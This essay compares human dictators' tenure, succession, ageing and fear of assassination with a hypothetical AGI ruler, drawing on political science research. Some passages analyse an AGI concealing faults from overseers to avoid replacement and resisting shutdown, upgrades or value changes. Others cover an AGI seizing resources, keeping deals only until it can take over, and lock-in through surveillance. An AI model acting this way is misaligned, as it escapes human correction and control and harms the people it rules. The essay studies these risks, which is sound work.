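A longer life would add less to a ruler's time in power if other people were likely to remove him first. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictator has an 8 per cent chance each year of losing power to other people and a 2 per cent chance of dying naturally. If these risks stay constant, his expected tenure is 1 divided by the total hazard rate, or 1/(0.08 + 0.02) = 10 years. Abolishing natural death raises this only to 1/0.08 = 12.5 years, because other people would usually have removed him anyway. If nobody could remove him either, his expected tenure would have no upper limit.

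Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar calculation with data on real leaders, which he describes in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He applied a Cox proportional hazards model to political scientists' databases of leaders. Such a model estimates how much a factor such as age multiplies the risk of losing power, while letting the underlying risk vary over a reign. It predicted that authoritarian leaders who did not age would stay in power four years longer on average than the current 12 or so. If the yearly risk of losing power were constant, an increase from 12 years to 16 would mean that ageing accounted for a quarter of that risk.

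Sandberg explained that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most fall to the dangerous people around them. *When Dictators Die* (2016) argues that even when a dictator dies in office, his system of rule is likely to survive him. Sandberg described his work as "playing around with a little statistical model" and gave no margin of error. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) cites the estimate and describes published results as forthcoming, so the four-year figure is best treated as rough.

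A few rulers can also be much more secure than the average. Wiblin and Harris report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. Stalin died in 1953, so Caplan's figure implies a constant risk of losing power of only about 0.3 per cent a year. A dictator with an expected tenure of 16 years would have about a 2 per cent chance of lasting those 65 years. Caplan and Sandberg could both be right if Stalin was much safer than most dictators.

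Over long periods, the rulers most secure in power would matter far more than the average one. Suppose there are 100 dictators who never age, of whom 98 each have an 8 per cent chance per year of being removed by other people and two each have a 0.1 per cent chance. After two centuries, all 98 would almost certainly have lost power, but each of the other two would have about an 82 per cent chance of still ruling.

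European monarchs seem to have been safer than modern dictators. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* found that 582 of 673 rulers died of natural causes, and that the median reign was about 27 years. The sample leaves out rulers who died before the age of 40, and a deposed king might die naturally in exile, so these figures do not show what share of reigns ended in natural death. But where natural death is the main danger, ending it would greatly lengthen tenure. If the dictator in the first example had a 2 per cent yearly chance of removal and an 8 per cent chance of natural death, ending natural death would extend his expected tenure from 10 years to 50.

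All these calculations treat death and removal as separate risks, but expecting a ruler to die can encourage people to remove him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a dictator's supporters stay loyal because they expect him to reward them later. Suppose he must keep the backing of ten people, his winning coalition, from a pool of 1,000 possible supporters. In a simple version of the theory, a member who helps a rival take over has a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition. A healthy, established ruler would almost certainly keep the member on. If the ruler has only an even chance of surviving, a loyal member's chance of keeping a place drops to about 50 per cent, so the member has much less to lose by changing sides.

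Their data fitted this account. Leaders whose supporters expected them to die soon were much more likely to lose power, especially in autocracies with small coalitions. The Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 were both chronically ill when their supporters failed to defend them against popular uprisings. A ruler who never became ill would avoid this danger, so ending natural death might add more to his tenure than the simple calculation would give.

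Ageing can also protect a ruler. *Alternation through Death* (2018) compared 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that violent rebellion was less likely under older dictators. A likely reason is that opponents would rather wait for an old dictator to die than risk a war. They could not wait for an unageing ruler to die, so some might fight instead. This is compatible with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results, because a dictator's illness could lead his own officials to desert him while his enemies outside the government waited.

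Time in office may also make a ruler safer. In *Time is Power*, Abramson and Velasco used the random timing of European monarchs' natural deaths to study the effects of long reigns. The successors of longer-ruling monarchs tended to be harder to depose and less constrained by parliaments. Abramson and Velasco attribute this to personal power that can pass from one ruler to the next. If an unageing ruler kept accumulating such power, his yearly risk of losing office might keep falling. If that risk started at 8 per cent and halved at the end of each decade, he would have about a one in five chance of never losing power.

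An AGI that did not age, but that people could still overthrow, might therefore rule only a little longer than a human dictator. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more durable AGI that would also survive accidents and assassinations by storing copies of itself in many places.

### Growing old in office

Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medical advances may have prolonged dictators' lives, or dictators may have become better at holding on to power.

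*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes, though the pattern depended on the type of regime. An old leader may be in a hurry to achieve something before he dies. He may also judge risks less well than he once did. These two causes are hard to tell apart by comparing leaders' ages, because a leader's abilities tend to decline as he has fewer years left.

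An AGI with no fixed lifespan would have no reason for this kind of haste, though it might still decline. An emulation would have strokes or dementia only if its model of the brain reproduced them, but it could accumulate far more experience than any human brain has held. Sandberg has suggested that a brain might eventually have to forget some things to make room for others, but nobody seems to have lived long enough to reach that limit.

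Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that leaders have strong incentives to hide serious illness, since supporters may desert a leader they believe to be dying. An AGI that noticed a fault in its own reasoning might have the same incentive to hide it if it expected people to replace it when they found out.

### Death as a motive

Some rulers want to influence the world after they die. Such a ruler might found a university, or start a war to recover a lost province, so that people will remember him well. His mortality limits what he can achieve, since other people will have to carry out his wishes after his death. An unageing AGI would have less need to leave a legacy, because it could stay in office and carry out its wishes itself.

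Fear of death may also affect what rulers believe. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, people manage this fear by belonging to something that will outlast them, such as a nation or religion, and by living up to its values. The theory predicts that people will defend their group's beliefs more strongly after being reminded of death. In one experiment, American students who had written about their own deaths showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated the experiment with about 2,200 participants at 21 laboratories and found no such effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory have disputed the analysis.

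The failed replication weakens the case for expecting an AGI to be less nationalistic or less eager for glory merely because it would not die. It tested only one way of reminding people of death, so it does not show that fear of death has no influence on rulers. But a social-instinct AGI with Approval Reward might want future generations to admire it even if it did not fear death.

### Whether expected shutdown would restore a short horizon

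An AGI that did not age might still expect people to switch it off or replace it with a newer system, and this risk is part of *h* in the bandit's formula. An AGI that expected a 12 per cent chance of shutdown each year, whatever it did, would have the same reason to seize everything as a dictator who expected a coup. If it knew the date of its shutdown, it might behave well until shortly beforehand. Some of the language-model kings in Borah's games similarly took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last.

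Thompson therefore warns against designing AI systems to care only about the near future. Other researchers have proposed this because such a system would have less to gain from seeking power or resisting shutdown. Both could be right. A short horizon may discourage an AI from starting a long campaign to take control, but it also gives an AI that is already in control less reason to preserve what it rules.

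Thompson thinks people would have some protection even from an AI with a single chance to take from them. They could refuse to produce more than they needed to live on. The AI would then find little worth stealing and would have to pay in advance for anything more. This assumes that everyone could keep refusing and that the AI could not force them to work.

The risk of shutdown could improve an AGI's conduct if bad behaviour made shutdown more likely. Suppose that the yearly risk of shutdown is 12 per cent, and that people also have an even chance of shutting the AGI down before it can complete a seizure. Attempting the seizure is then worth 4 on average, compared with 6.7 for restraint. Old age gives a human ruler no comparable reason to behave well, because it kills good and bad rulers alike.

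Shutdown may also be less final than death. If people might restart the AGI later, it could regard shutdown as an interruption. And if it cared more about the world than about its own survival, it might not mind giving way to a copy or a successor with the same goals. How far ahead it planned would then depend on how long it expected rulers with those goals to stay in power.

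## Succession, and whether a mind that is never replaced keeps its values

A human ruler must eventually hand over power, and his supporters know it. If he names an heir strong enough to rule, the heir may decide not to wait. If he names nobody, ambitious people will start preparing for a struggle while he is still alive. An AGI that never had to hand over power would avoid this problem. But its subjects would lose one of the usual ways a government's aims change, which is the arrival of a new ruler. The aims could still change if the AGI's own values did.

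### The trouble with heirs

As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found, supporters may desert a ruler who seems unlikely to live long enough to reward them. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes how the lack of an heir adds to the danger. The ruler's supporters know that whoever wins the struggle after his death will probably get rid of the losers. Some may attempt a coup before he dies, because a successful plotter becomes the person others rally around. Naming an heir removes the uncertainty, but it gives the heir a motive to remove the ruler and a position that helps him collect allies. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

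In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, deals with both dangers. Everyone knows who will rule next, and a son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die. A brother of about the ruler's age cannot expect to outlive him by much, so he has more reason to seize the throne while the ruler is alive.

Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In some states the eldest son inherited. In others the elite chose the monarch, usually from the royal family. Elsewhere, mainly in Slavic countries, the throne went to the ruler's eldest brother. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if people within the country murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

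| | Eldest son inherits | Elite chooses | Eldest brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. To check, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state, using the twelve states that changed their succession rule. After allowing for parliaments, religion and the fate of the previous monarch, they found that the risk of deposition was 66 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. Fixed differences between countries can't explain this result, but a state might still have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were growing stronger for other reasons.

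Monarchs succeeded by their brothers were at least four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by their sons. That fits Tullock's argument, but usurpers often keep the king's son off the throne, so part of the gap may reflect the effect of deposition on who succeeds. Although relatives could be a threat, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that large families also protected European monarchs against challengers from the rest of the elite.

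Succession also mattered to a ruler's subjects. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes the deaths of monarchs as violent moments that brought civil wars and wars between states. According to *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars when monarchs died. But the eldest son might be a child or a fool, and Kokkonen and Sundell found tentative signs that for the first two or three centuries primogeniture made monarchs more likely to lose their thrones to foreign enemies.

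An AGI that could neither age nor be destroyed would need no heir, so its subjects would avoid wars of succession. An AGI that could be destroyed might store a copy of itself as its heir. Its supporters would know who came next, and the copy could not plot while it was not running. For the ruler, the copy would be a better heir than a son, although anyone who could start it would hold a good deal of power.

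### What a ruler's death changes

Whether a ruler is ever replaced matters little if successors usually govern much as their predecessors did. Comparing governments before and after a change of leader is a poor test of this, because leaders often lose power when the economy is already in trouble. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident after the Second World War, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

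They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether these changes were larger than the country's usual ones. Let *J* be the variance of the changes around leaders' deaths, divided by the variance one would expect if leaders made no difference. Their model implies that

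*J* = 1 + *T*θ²(1 − ρ) / σ².

Here *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, and θ is the extra annual growth that comes from a leader one standard deviation better than average. ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next.

Jones and Olken compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office. Their test statistic, *J*, was about 1.31, where 1 would be expected if leaders had no effect. Assuming five-year periods before and after each death (*T*), a standard deviation in annual growth of 6 percentage points (σ), and no correlation between the quality of successive leaders (ρ), a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality (θ) changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. That is a large effect for one person to have on a national economy. The estimate for autocrats was 2.1 points,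 while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth.

If each ruler is exactly like the last, the correlation ρ between successive rulers is 1, and a ruler's death changes nothing, however much power he had. Replacing an AGI with an identical copy would likewise change nothing. Human successors differ from their predecessors, sometimes dramatically. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and by 5.9 per cent a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year afterwards.

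Across all 57 deaths, however, the average change in growth was almost exactly zero, because countries lost good leaders as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken also found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would improve when he died. If power steadily corrupted rulers in ways that harmed the economy, growth should have improved more after the deaths of long-serving leaders. This is some evidence against a simple reading of Lord Acton, although the sample is small and a cruel ruler can preside over fast growth.

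Death did not give countries better rulers on average, but it did limit how long any one ruler lasted. An autocrat one standard deviation worse than average lowers growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. If he ruled for a century, the country would end up with about an eighth of the income it would have had under an average ruler. If ten autocrats ruled in that century instead, each unrelated in quality to the last, good and bad rulers would partly offset one another. An equally unlucky century would then leave the country with about half the income it would have had under average rulers. An unageing AGI would remove this averaging, so people would feel the full effect of a single ruler, whether good or bad.

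Easterly and Pennings question whether autocrats matter more. They found that leaders in non-democracies were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect on growth. They tested leaders individually, while Jones and Olken pooled many leaders' deaths, so both findings could be right. If growth is more erratic in autocracies, for example, one autocrat's influence would be harder to detect even if autocrats as a group had more of it.

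A ruler's death also need not bring down his regime, as *When Dictators Die* argued. Jones and Olken's results suggest that political parties are one reason. They found that the deaths of autocrats strongly affected economic growth in countries without parties, but had no detectable effect in countries with them. A party that outlives the ruler can choose a similar successor, and can restrain whoever it chooses. But parties do not always prevent a change of direction. Deng Xiaoping led the same party as Mao and moved China towards markets. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

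Caplan's claim is a judgement about two countries, and Jones and Olken's result is an average over a small number of deaths, so they conflict less than they seem to. The regime usually survives a ruler's death, and often its policies do too, but a successor is free to drop a policy that the old ruler would never have given up. An AGI that ruled without a party or legislature would most resemble the autocrats whose personal qualities seem to have mattered most, so never replacing it would matter more than never replacing a prime minister.

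### How to preserve a ruler's values

Dynasties and parties preserve a founder's wishes badly. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an institution that ran on software could do much better. They focus on whether this is feasible and say little about whether anyone is likely to do it.

The first step is to store a whole mind. We can read what the Bible's writers thought, but we can't ask them about technologies they never imagined. A stored brain emulation could answer such questions, and so could an AGI that had discussed difficult cases at length with the institution's founders.

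The next step is to protect the stored mind from small errors. Suppose damage gives each stored digit a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and uses the majority value for each digit, the chance of a wrong digit drops to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it drops to about 1 in 100,000. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. The institution can protect computation in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result.

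This works only if the errors are independent, and a fire could destroy every copy in the same building. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that were lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

A mind stored as a file can be preserved, but a ruler has to act, and an AGI that acts will learn things that might alter its values. Finnveden and his co-authors propose that, for an important decision, the institution should start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it what it needs to know and ask for its judgement. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

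The way somebody briefs the copy could affect its answer, so the institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. For routine work, it could use thoroughly tested systems, reset them often, and have less experienced copies watch for signs of disloyalty.

A majority vote among copies would protect against random changes. If nine copies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of drifting, a majority would drift less than once in a thousand votes. Voting would not help against an argument that persuades every copy. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could guard against such arguments by training simple AI systems to recognise and block them. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose.

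Finnveden and his co-authors think the case for reliable storage is solid. They are less sure that AGI systems would keep their goals, and say they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to accept stagnation could achieve it. Their argument assumes that the institution starts out dominant. They also acknowledge that repeatedly resetting minds could gravely wrong them if they have moral standing.

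The scheme limits the power of systems that have been learning for a long time and gives the final say to copies that have not. This protects an institution against its servants more readily than it protects anyone against a ruler. An AGI that ruled continuously would be such a long-learning system, so to stay true to its original values it would have to let an earlier version of itself overrule it. A president in his fifth decade of office would probably not defer to the opinions he held at thirty, and would say he had learned a great deal since. An emulation might feel the same way.

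### Why a lasting mind might still change

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would bring stability. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his response to an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and often change their values. People also change during their lives. Software does not age, but it still deteriorates, and programmers change it. He also questions whether any single power is likely to take over the world and impose its values, which the more dramatic predictions of lock-in require.

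Hanson's example of individual people is a better guide to an AGI than the example of firms, because people change without being replaced. A firm's values can change without anyone changing their mind, because its founders leave and other people take their jobs. A single AGI that stayed in charge would not have this turnover.

*AGI and Lock-in* lists starvation, aging, social pressure, and new facts or arguments among the causes of change in people's values. An AGI without a body would not starve and need not age. A social-instinct AGI with Approval Reward might still respond to social pressure. Almost any AGI would encounter new facts, and in a mind like ours there may be no clear boundary between facts and values. For example, an AGI might be committed to protecting every citizen. If people began to copy themselves, it would have to decide whether each copy was a citizen, and its original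 commitment might not settle this. Whatever it decided would change what the commitment required.

Byrnes describes two related dilemmas in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The first is about a brain-like AGI's gut reactions. Suppose some system labels situations as honest or dishonest, and the AGI learns from those labels to feel good or bad about them. If the labeling continues, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant by honesty, and the AGI will learn the wrong reactions. If the labeling stops, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions may no longer attach to the right things.

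The second dilemma is whether to fix some of the AGI's values permanently. Unless its designers fix its opposition to torture, nobody can be sure that it will still oppose torture after great changes in technology and understanding. But fixing its values would prevent moral progress, and the fixed values might fail in a world the designers had not foreseen.

Byrnes finds every option uncomfortable. He leans towards letting the AGI keep learning, with its values open to change as people's are, and trusting it to use foresight to protect the values it considers important. This is plausible for a person who avoids gambling because he knows what it would do to him. It is less reassuring in a ruler, who might come to enjoy domination and use the same foresight to protect that enjoyment. Byrnes also notes that an AGI could severely change its outlook just by thinking about philosophy, so keeping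 new technology away from it would not be enough to preserve its values.

An AGI could keep its values from changing by editing itself. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes it impossible for himself to doubt his faith. Someone might also adopt a preference along with a desire to keep it, and would then not want to undo the change. An AGI would not need perfect stability from the start. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant power could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to work out how to last for centuries. Value drift is most likely to disrupt its plans early on, before it has the tools to prevent drift.

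Even if an AGI's values drifted, this would be a poor substitute for succession. Human successors have usually spent years living under the old ruler, and some have suffered from his mistakes. Mao, for example, purged Deng before Deng came to lead China. An AGI that changed its mind would do so based on its own experience of ruling. Its values might drift towards kindness or away from it, and its subjects could not expect somebody with a different history to take its place.

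MacAskill raises a similar worry about whole societies. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses when older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, it could stall if people never died, or if they designed their successors to agree with them. MacAskill argues that a future dictatorship might then need no secret police, because the population would have been made to approve of it. He considers these outcomes uncertain, but likely enough that early choices about AGI could affect the very distant future.

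### Whether an upgrade is a succession

Developers already replace language models with successors, often withdrawing the older ones within a few years. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training, so a developer that keeps the weights can run the old model again. A model retired this way resembles a king who has abdicated, since he can return, and people who dislike his successor may try to bring him back.

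An AGI that ruled a country might also have to be replaced by something more capable. Training a new system from scratch would be a succession, even if it took the old one's name, because its values might differ. Moving the same mind to faster chips would not be a succession in any sense that mattered to its subjects. Many upgrades would fall between these two cases, with the new version keeping the old memories but reasoning in new ways.

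One test would be to restart the old version and ask whether it endorsed the new version's decisions. If it objected, the new version's values might have changed, or it might have understood something that the old one could not. Somebody would have to judge which explanation was right. If a dead king could come back and he disapproved of his son's policies, he would have the same difficulty.

The crown-prince problem might also return. A more capable successor could take over before its predecessor was ready, so the predecessor would have a reason to delay it or keep it weak. But unlike a king, an AGI might be able to design its heir's motives. Byrnes expects that his proposed designs, if they worked at all, would survive an AGI's attempts to modify itself or build successors, but says he has not thought about this very carefully.

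An AGI that never died could still have a less stable regime than a line of kings, because it might face succession far more often. Under primogeniture, a European monarchy had four or five successions in a century, while an AGI that replaced itself with an upgraded version every year would have a hundred. If each upgrade had a 1 per cent chance of seriously altering its values, the chance of at least one such change in that time would be about 63 per cent.

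An AGI with no rivals could refuse upgrades to avoid the risk of its values changing. If it had powerful rivals, it would be under pressure to make way for a more capable version, even one whose values it could not fully predict. Medieval elites faced a similar pressure. They often preferred to choose their king, despite the struggles this caused, because they needed someone who could lead them against foreign enemies.

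## Bodily vulnerability: fear, safety and fellow feeling

A king with a grown heir and contented nobles could still be stabbed to death. Fear of assassination has made many rulers cruel, and assassins have ended some cruel reigns early. An AGI with copies on many machines would have no single body for an enemy to attack, so it might escape both the fear and the danger.

### Hobbes and Xenophon on fear

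In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining forces with others. Nobody is therefore strong enough to be safe alone, and striking first is often the most sensible protection. Hobbes concluded that everyone has a reason to accept a sovereign who can punish attackers. This includes the strong, because their strength does not protect them while they sleep.

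Xenophon's *Hiero*, a Greek dialogue from the fourth century BC, describes a ruler's fears from his own point of view. The poet Simonides assumes that Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, must enjoy life. Hiero answers that he lives as if he were always at war. He fears crowds, solitude, being without guards, and the guards themselves. Brave citizens worry him because they might fight for their freedom, and just ones because the people might prefer them as rulers. Once a tyrant has got rid of such people, he has only bad men left to employ. He can't retire either, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed or bring back those he has killed. Simonides replies that Hiero could make himself safer by governing well, for instance by using his mercenaries to protect the whole city.

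Hobbes argues that fear gives people a reason to make peace, but it gives Hiero a reason to kill his best citizens. Hobbes's subjects can rely on the sovereign to enforce their agreement, while no one stands above a tyrant and his rivals to enforce theirs. This problem is central to Svolik's account of modern dictatorship in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. A dictator and his allies may agree to share power, but no independent authority can hold them to it, and any of them may resort to violence.

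### How dictators lose power

Svolik examined the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process. He was able to establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Svolik calls these removals coups, whether or not the army took part. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These counts fit Sandberg's remark that most dictators fall to the people around them.

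Coups have become a smaller part of the danger since the Cold War. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* attributes this partly to the decline of military regimes, which made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 per cent afterwards.

Few of Svolik's dictators were assassinated, but a coup also depends on the ruler having a body. Plotters can arrest him, and he may resign because they could shoot him if he refused. Their treatment of him afterwards gives other rulers good reason to be afraid. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a database of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 that includes each leader's fate in the year after leaving office.

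| How the leader left office | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the country's normal rules | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregularly, usually by force | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removed by a foreign state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Some of this difference may have causes other than the way the leader left. Coups are more common in violent countries, and people may be keener to overthrow leaders who have already earned a harsh punishment. But a ruler who expects a coup can reasonably expect exile, prison or death to follow.

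Staying out of office may be no safer than holding it. Of the eight Haitian presidents who lost power between December 1908 and July 1915, four went into exile, one went to prison and three died violently. Goemans and his co-authors ask why anyone would have wanted the job. One possible reason is that a prominent politician who did not become president risked persecution by the person who did.

### How fear turns into abuse

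*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) examines whether leaders choose policies with this punishment in mind. Many political scientists had supposed that a leader in trouble at home might start a war to rally support, but the evidence was mixed. Goemans found that international conflict significantly affected a leader's risk of irregular removal but barely affected the risk of regular removal. The theory may therefore apply only to leaders who fear something like a coup. For them, a war is also a chance to send dangerous officers to the front.

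Idi Amin of Uganda seems to have used war in this way. In 1978, with the economy collapsing and the army restless, he began purging his inner circle. His vice-president, who also commanded the armed forces, had a highly suspicious car accident. Two army regiments then revolted. Amin's forces crushed the revolt, and he sent soldiers into Tanzania after the survivors. When Tanzanian troops recaptured the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers. They believed these were mutineers who had been executed and left there to look like battle casualties. The war went badly for Amin, and he fled Uganda in 1979. He had used force against his own army shortly before he needed it to fight Tanzania. Stalin had similarly purged three of the Red Army's five marshals in the years before Germany invaded.

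Fear can also make a ruler keep fighting a losing war. Goemans concluded in earlier research that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after realising they were losing because they feared what would happen to them if they lost office. In peacetime, a ruler may cling to office for the same reason. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that 23 per cent of rulers who lost power in sub-Saharan Africa after the Cold War went into exile, about 8 per cent went to jail and 5 per cent lost their lives. Bill and Hillary Clinton, by contrast, earned $140 million from speeches in the United States between 2007 and 2015.

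A safe place to go can make a ruler readier to leave. The political scientist Krcmaric contrasts Amin, who lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who fought to the death in 2011 although several states had offered him sanctuary. In 1998, states agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet. Before then, leaders responsible for mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders, but they have since been about six times less likely to do so, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*. Syria's Bashar al-Assad, whom the article cites as a ruler who would not leave, became an exception when he fled to Russia in December 2024. The threat of prosecution may also deter some leaders from committing atrocities, so its overall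 effect is uncertain.

Dictators can also protect themselves by law before they leave power. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that those who left their own constitution in force when their country became democratic were less likely to suffer severe punishment.

Fear can restrain abuse as well as cause it. Svolik argues that only the threat of a coup effectively deters a dictator from taking more power from his allies. If he gets away with several such attempts, he may become too strong for them to remove. Stalin reached this position after his purges and ruled until his fatal stroke. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century and then retired.

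Rulers who became safe from their allies did not reliably become gentle. Stalin went on imprisoning people after nobody in his circle could plausibly challenge him, and Mao's most destructive campaigns came after he had begun overruling his colleagues. This is some evidence that fear was not their only motive. But both men could still be killed, and both may have underestimated how safe they were.

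### Assassination as a limit on rule

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken estimated the effects of assassination by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. These effects are hard to isolate by comparing countries with and without assassinations, because assassins tend to strike in troubled times, but whether an attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

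Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of these, and 59 leaders died. Countries where an assassin killed an autocrat were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than countries where the autocrat survived an attempt. The assassination of democratic leaders had no comparable effect. Weaker evidence suggested that failed attempts made democracy slightly less likely, perhaps because the surviving ruler cracked down.

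The comparison makes it fairly clear that the autocrats' deaths caused the change, though the sample is only 59 deaths, split between autocracies and democracies. The comparison also leaves out any cruelty or caution that the fear of assassination produces in rulers whom nobody attacks. Jones and Olken also found that a leader's death tended to intensify small armed conflicts, so assassinating an autocrat can do harm too.

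### An AGI with backups

If an AGI with backups lost a machine, it would lose only what it had learned since the last backup. About a quarter of the serious attacks in Jones and Olken's data killed the leader. If an attack on an AGI had the same independent chance of destroying each of ten sites, it would destroy all ten less than once in a million attempts. The remaining attacks would in effect be failed assassinations, which may be worse for the AGI's subjects than no attack.

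Identical copies might not fail independently, because they would share the same software flaws and one piece of malicious code might disable them all. Backups would also create a new danger. An enemy who stole one could run it thousands of times to find which threats or lies worked on it, and then use them against the copy in power. Stalin's enemies had no copy of him to test. An AGI might therefore guard its backups as anxiously as Hiero guarded his food.

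If its backups were secure, the AGI would have less reason than a human ruler to purge people on suspicion. An officer might kill a president, but a technician who sabotaged one data centre would only be a nuisance to the AGI. It could therefore employ brave and honest people at less risk to itself. It could also give up power more safely than a human tyrant if it kept a copy of itself where its successors could not reach it.

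Its successors might not accept this. Goemans points out that people who overthrow a leader often punish him so that he cannot gather support and return. A stored AGI could return, as an abdicated king could, so the new government would have a strong reason to hunt down every backup. If the AGI foresaw this, it might refuse to step down. A promise to store it safely could give it the security that a villa in Saudi Arabia gave Amin, but the AGI would need some reason to believe the promise.

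An AGI that nobody could kill would also lack the reason Hobbes's strong man has for accepting the law, which is that weaker people could kill him. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make a similar argument about deals between people and AI systems. Peace between two nuclear powers can be stable if each could destroy the other, but it may collapse if one finds a reliable way to destroy its rival without being destroyed itself. Bengio and his co-authors expect a self-preserving AI to keep to a deal with people only until it can take over.

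In 1751 the philosopher David Hume imagined an extreme case of this imbalance, in which rational creatures lived among us but were too weak to ever make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but would owe them no justice, because they could not enforce any claim against us. People ruled by an invulnerable AGI would be in these creatures' position and would have to depend on its kindness.

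### What it might fear instead of death

Even an AGI with many copies could be in danger, because people might find a way to shut down all the copies at once or a rival AI might destroy them. Somebody might also change what the AGI wants. A human ruler has little reason to fear this, since his enemies can imprison him but cannot edit his brain to make him sincerely devoted to their cause. An AGI that cared strongly about some goal might prefer deletion to alteration, because an altered version could work against that goal.

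An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to keep itself running (instrumental convergence). Bengio and colleagues add that imitating people might teach an AI to protect itself. Its makers might also give it this drive deliberately, because they want AI to replace humanity or because they want a more humanlike companion. If such an AI learned that a newer version would replace it, it might act against people at once, even if its plan would probably fail.

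An AI that reasoned its way to self-preservation would presumably relax, at least somewhat, as it became safer. A self-preservation drive copied from people might not weaken in this way. Many people are afraid on a glass floor because they can see the drop, and knowing that the floor will hold them only partly reassures them. A whole brain emulation might likewise panic at the thought of shutdown even if an identical copy was ready to start.

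The emulation might also believe that restarting a backup would create someone else with its memories. It would then regard the end of its present run as death, and would have the same motive as Hiero to get rid of anyone who might cause it. The backups would not reduce this fear, though they would still protect the regime. The emulation's enemies would gain little by ending the present run, since a backup would take over with the same fears.

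An AGI that felt no fear might still take precautions for practical reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution run by AGI systems could cheaply watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or forming a rival power. Such surveillance might involve less bloodshed than Stalin's purges, but it would leave people with even less chance of removing a bad ruler.

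### Whether care for others requires a body at risk

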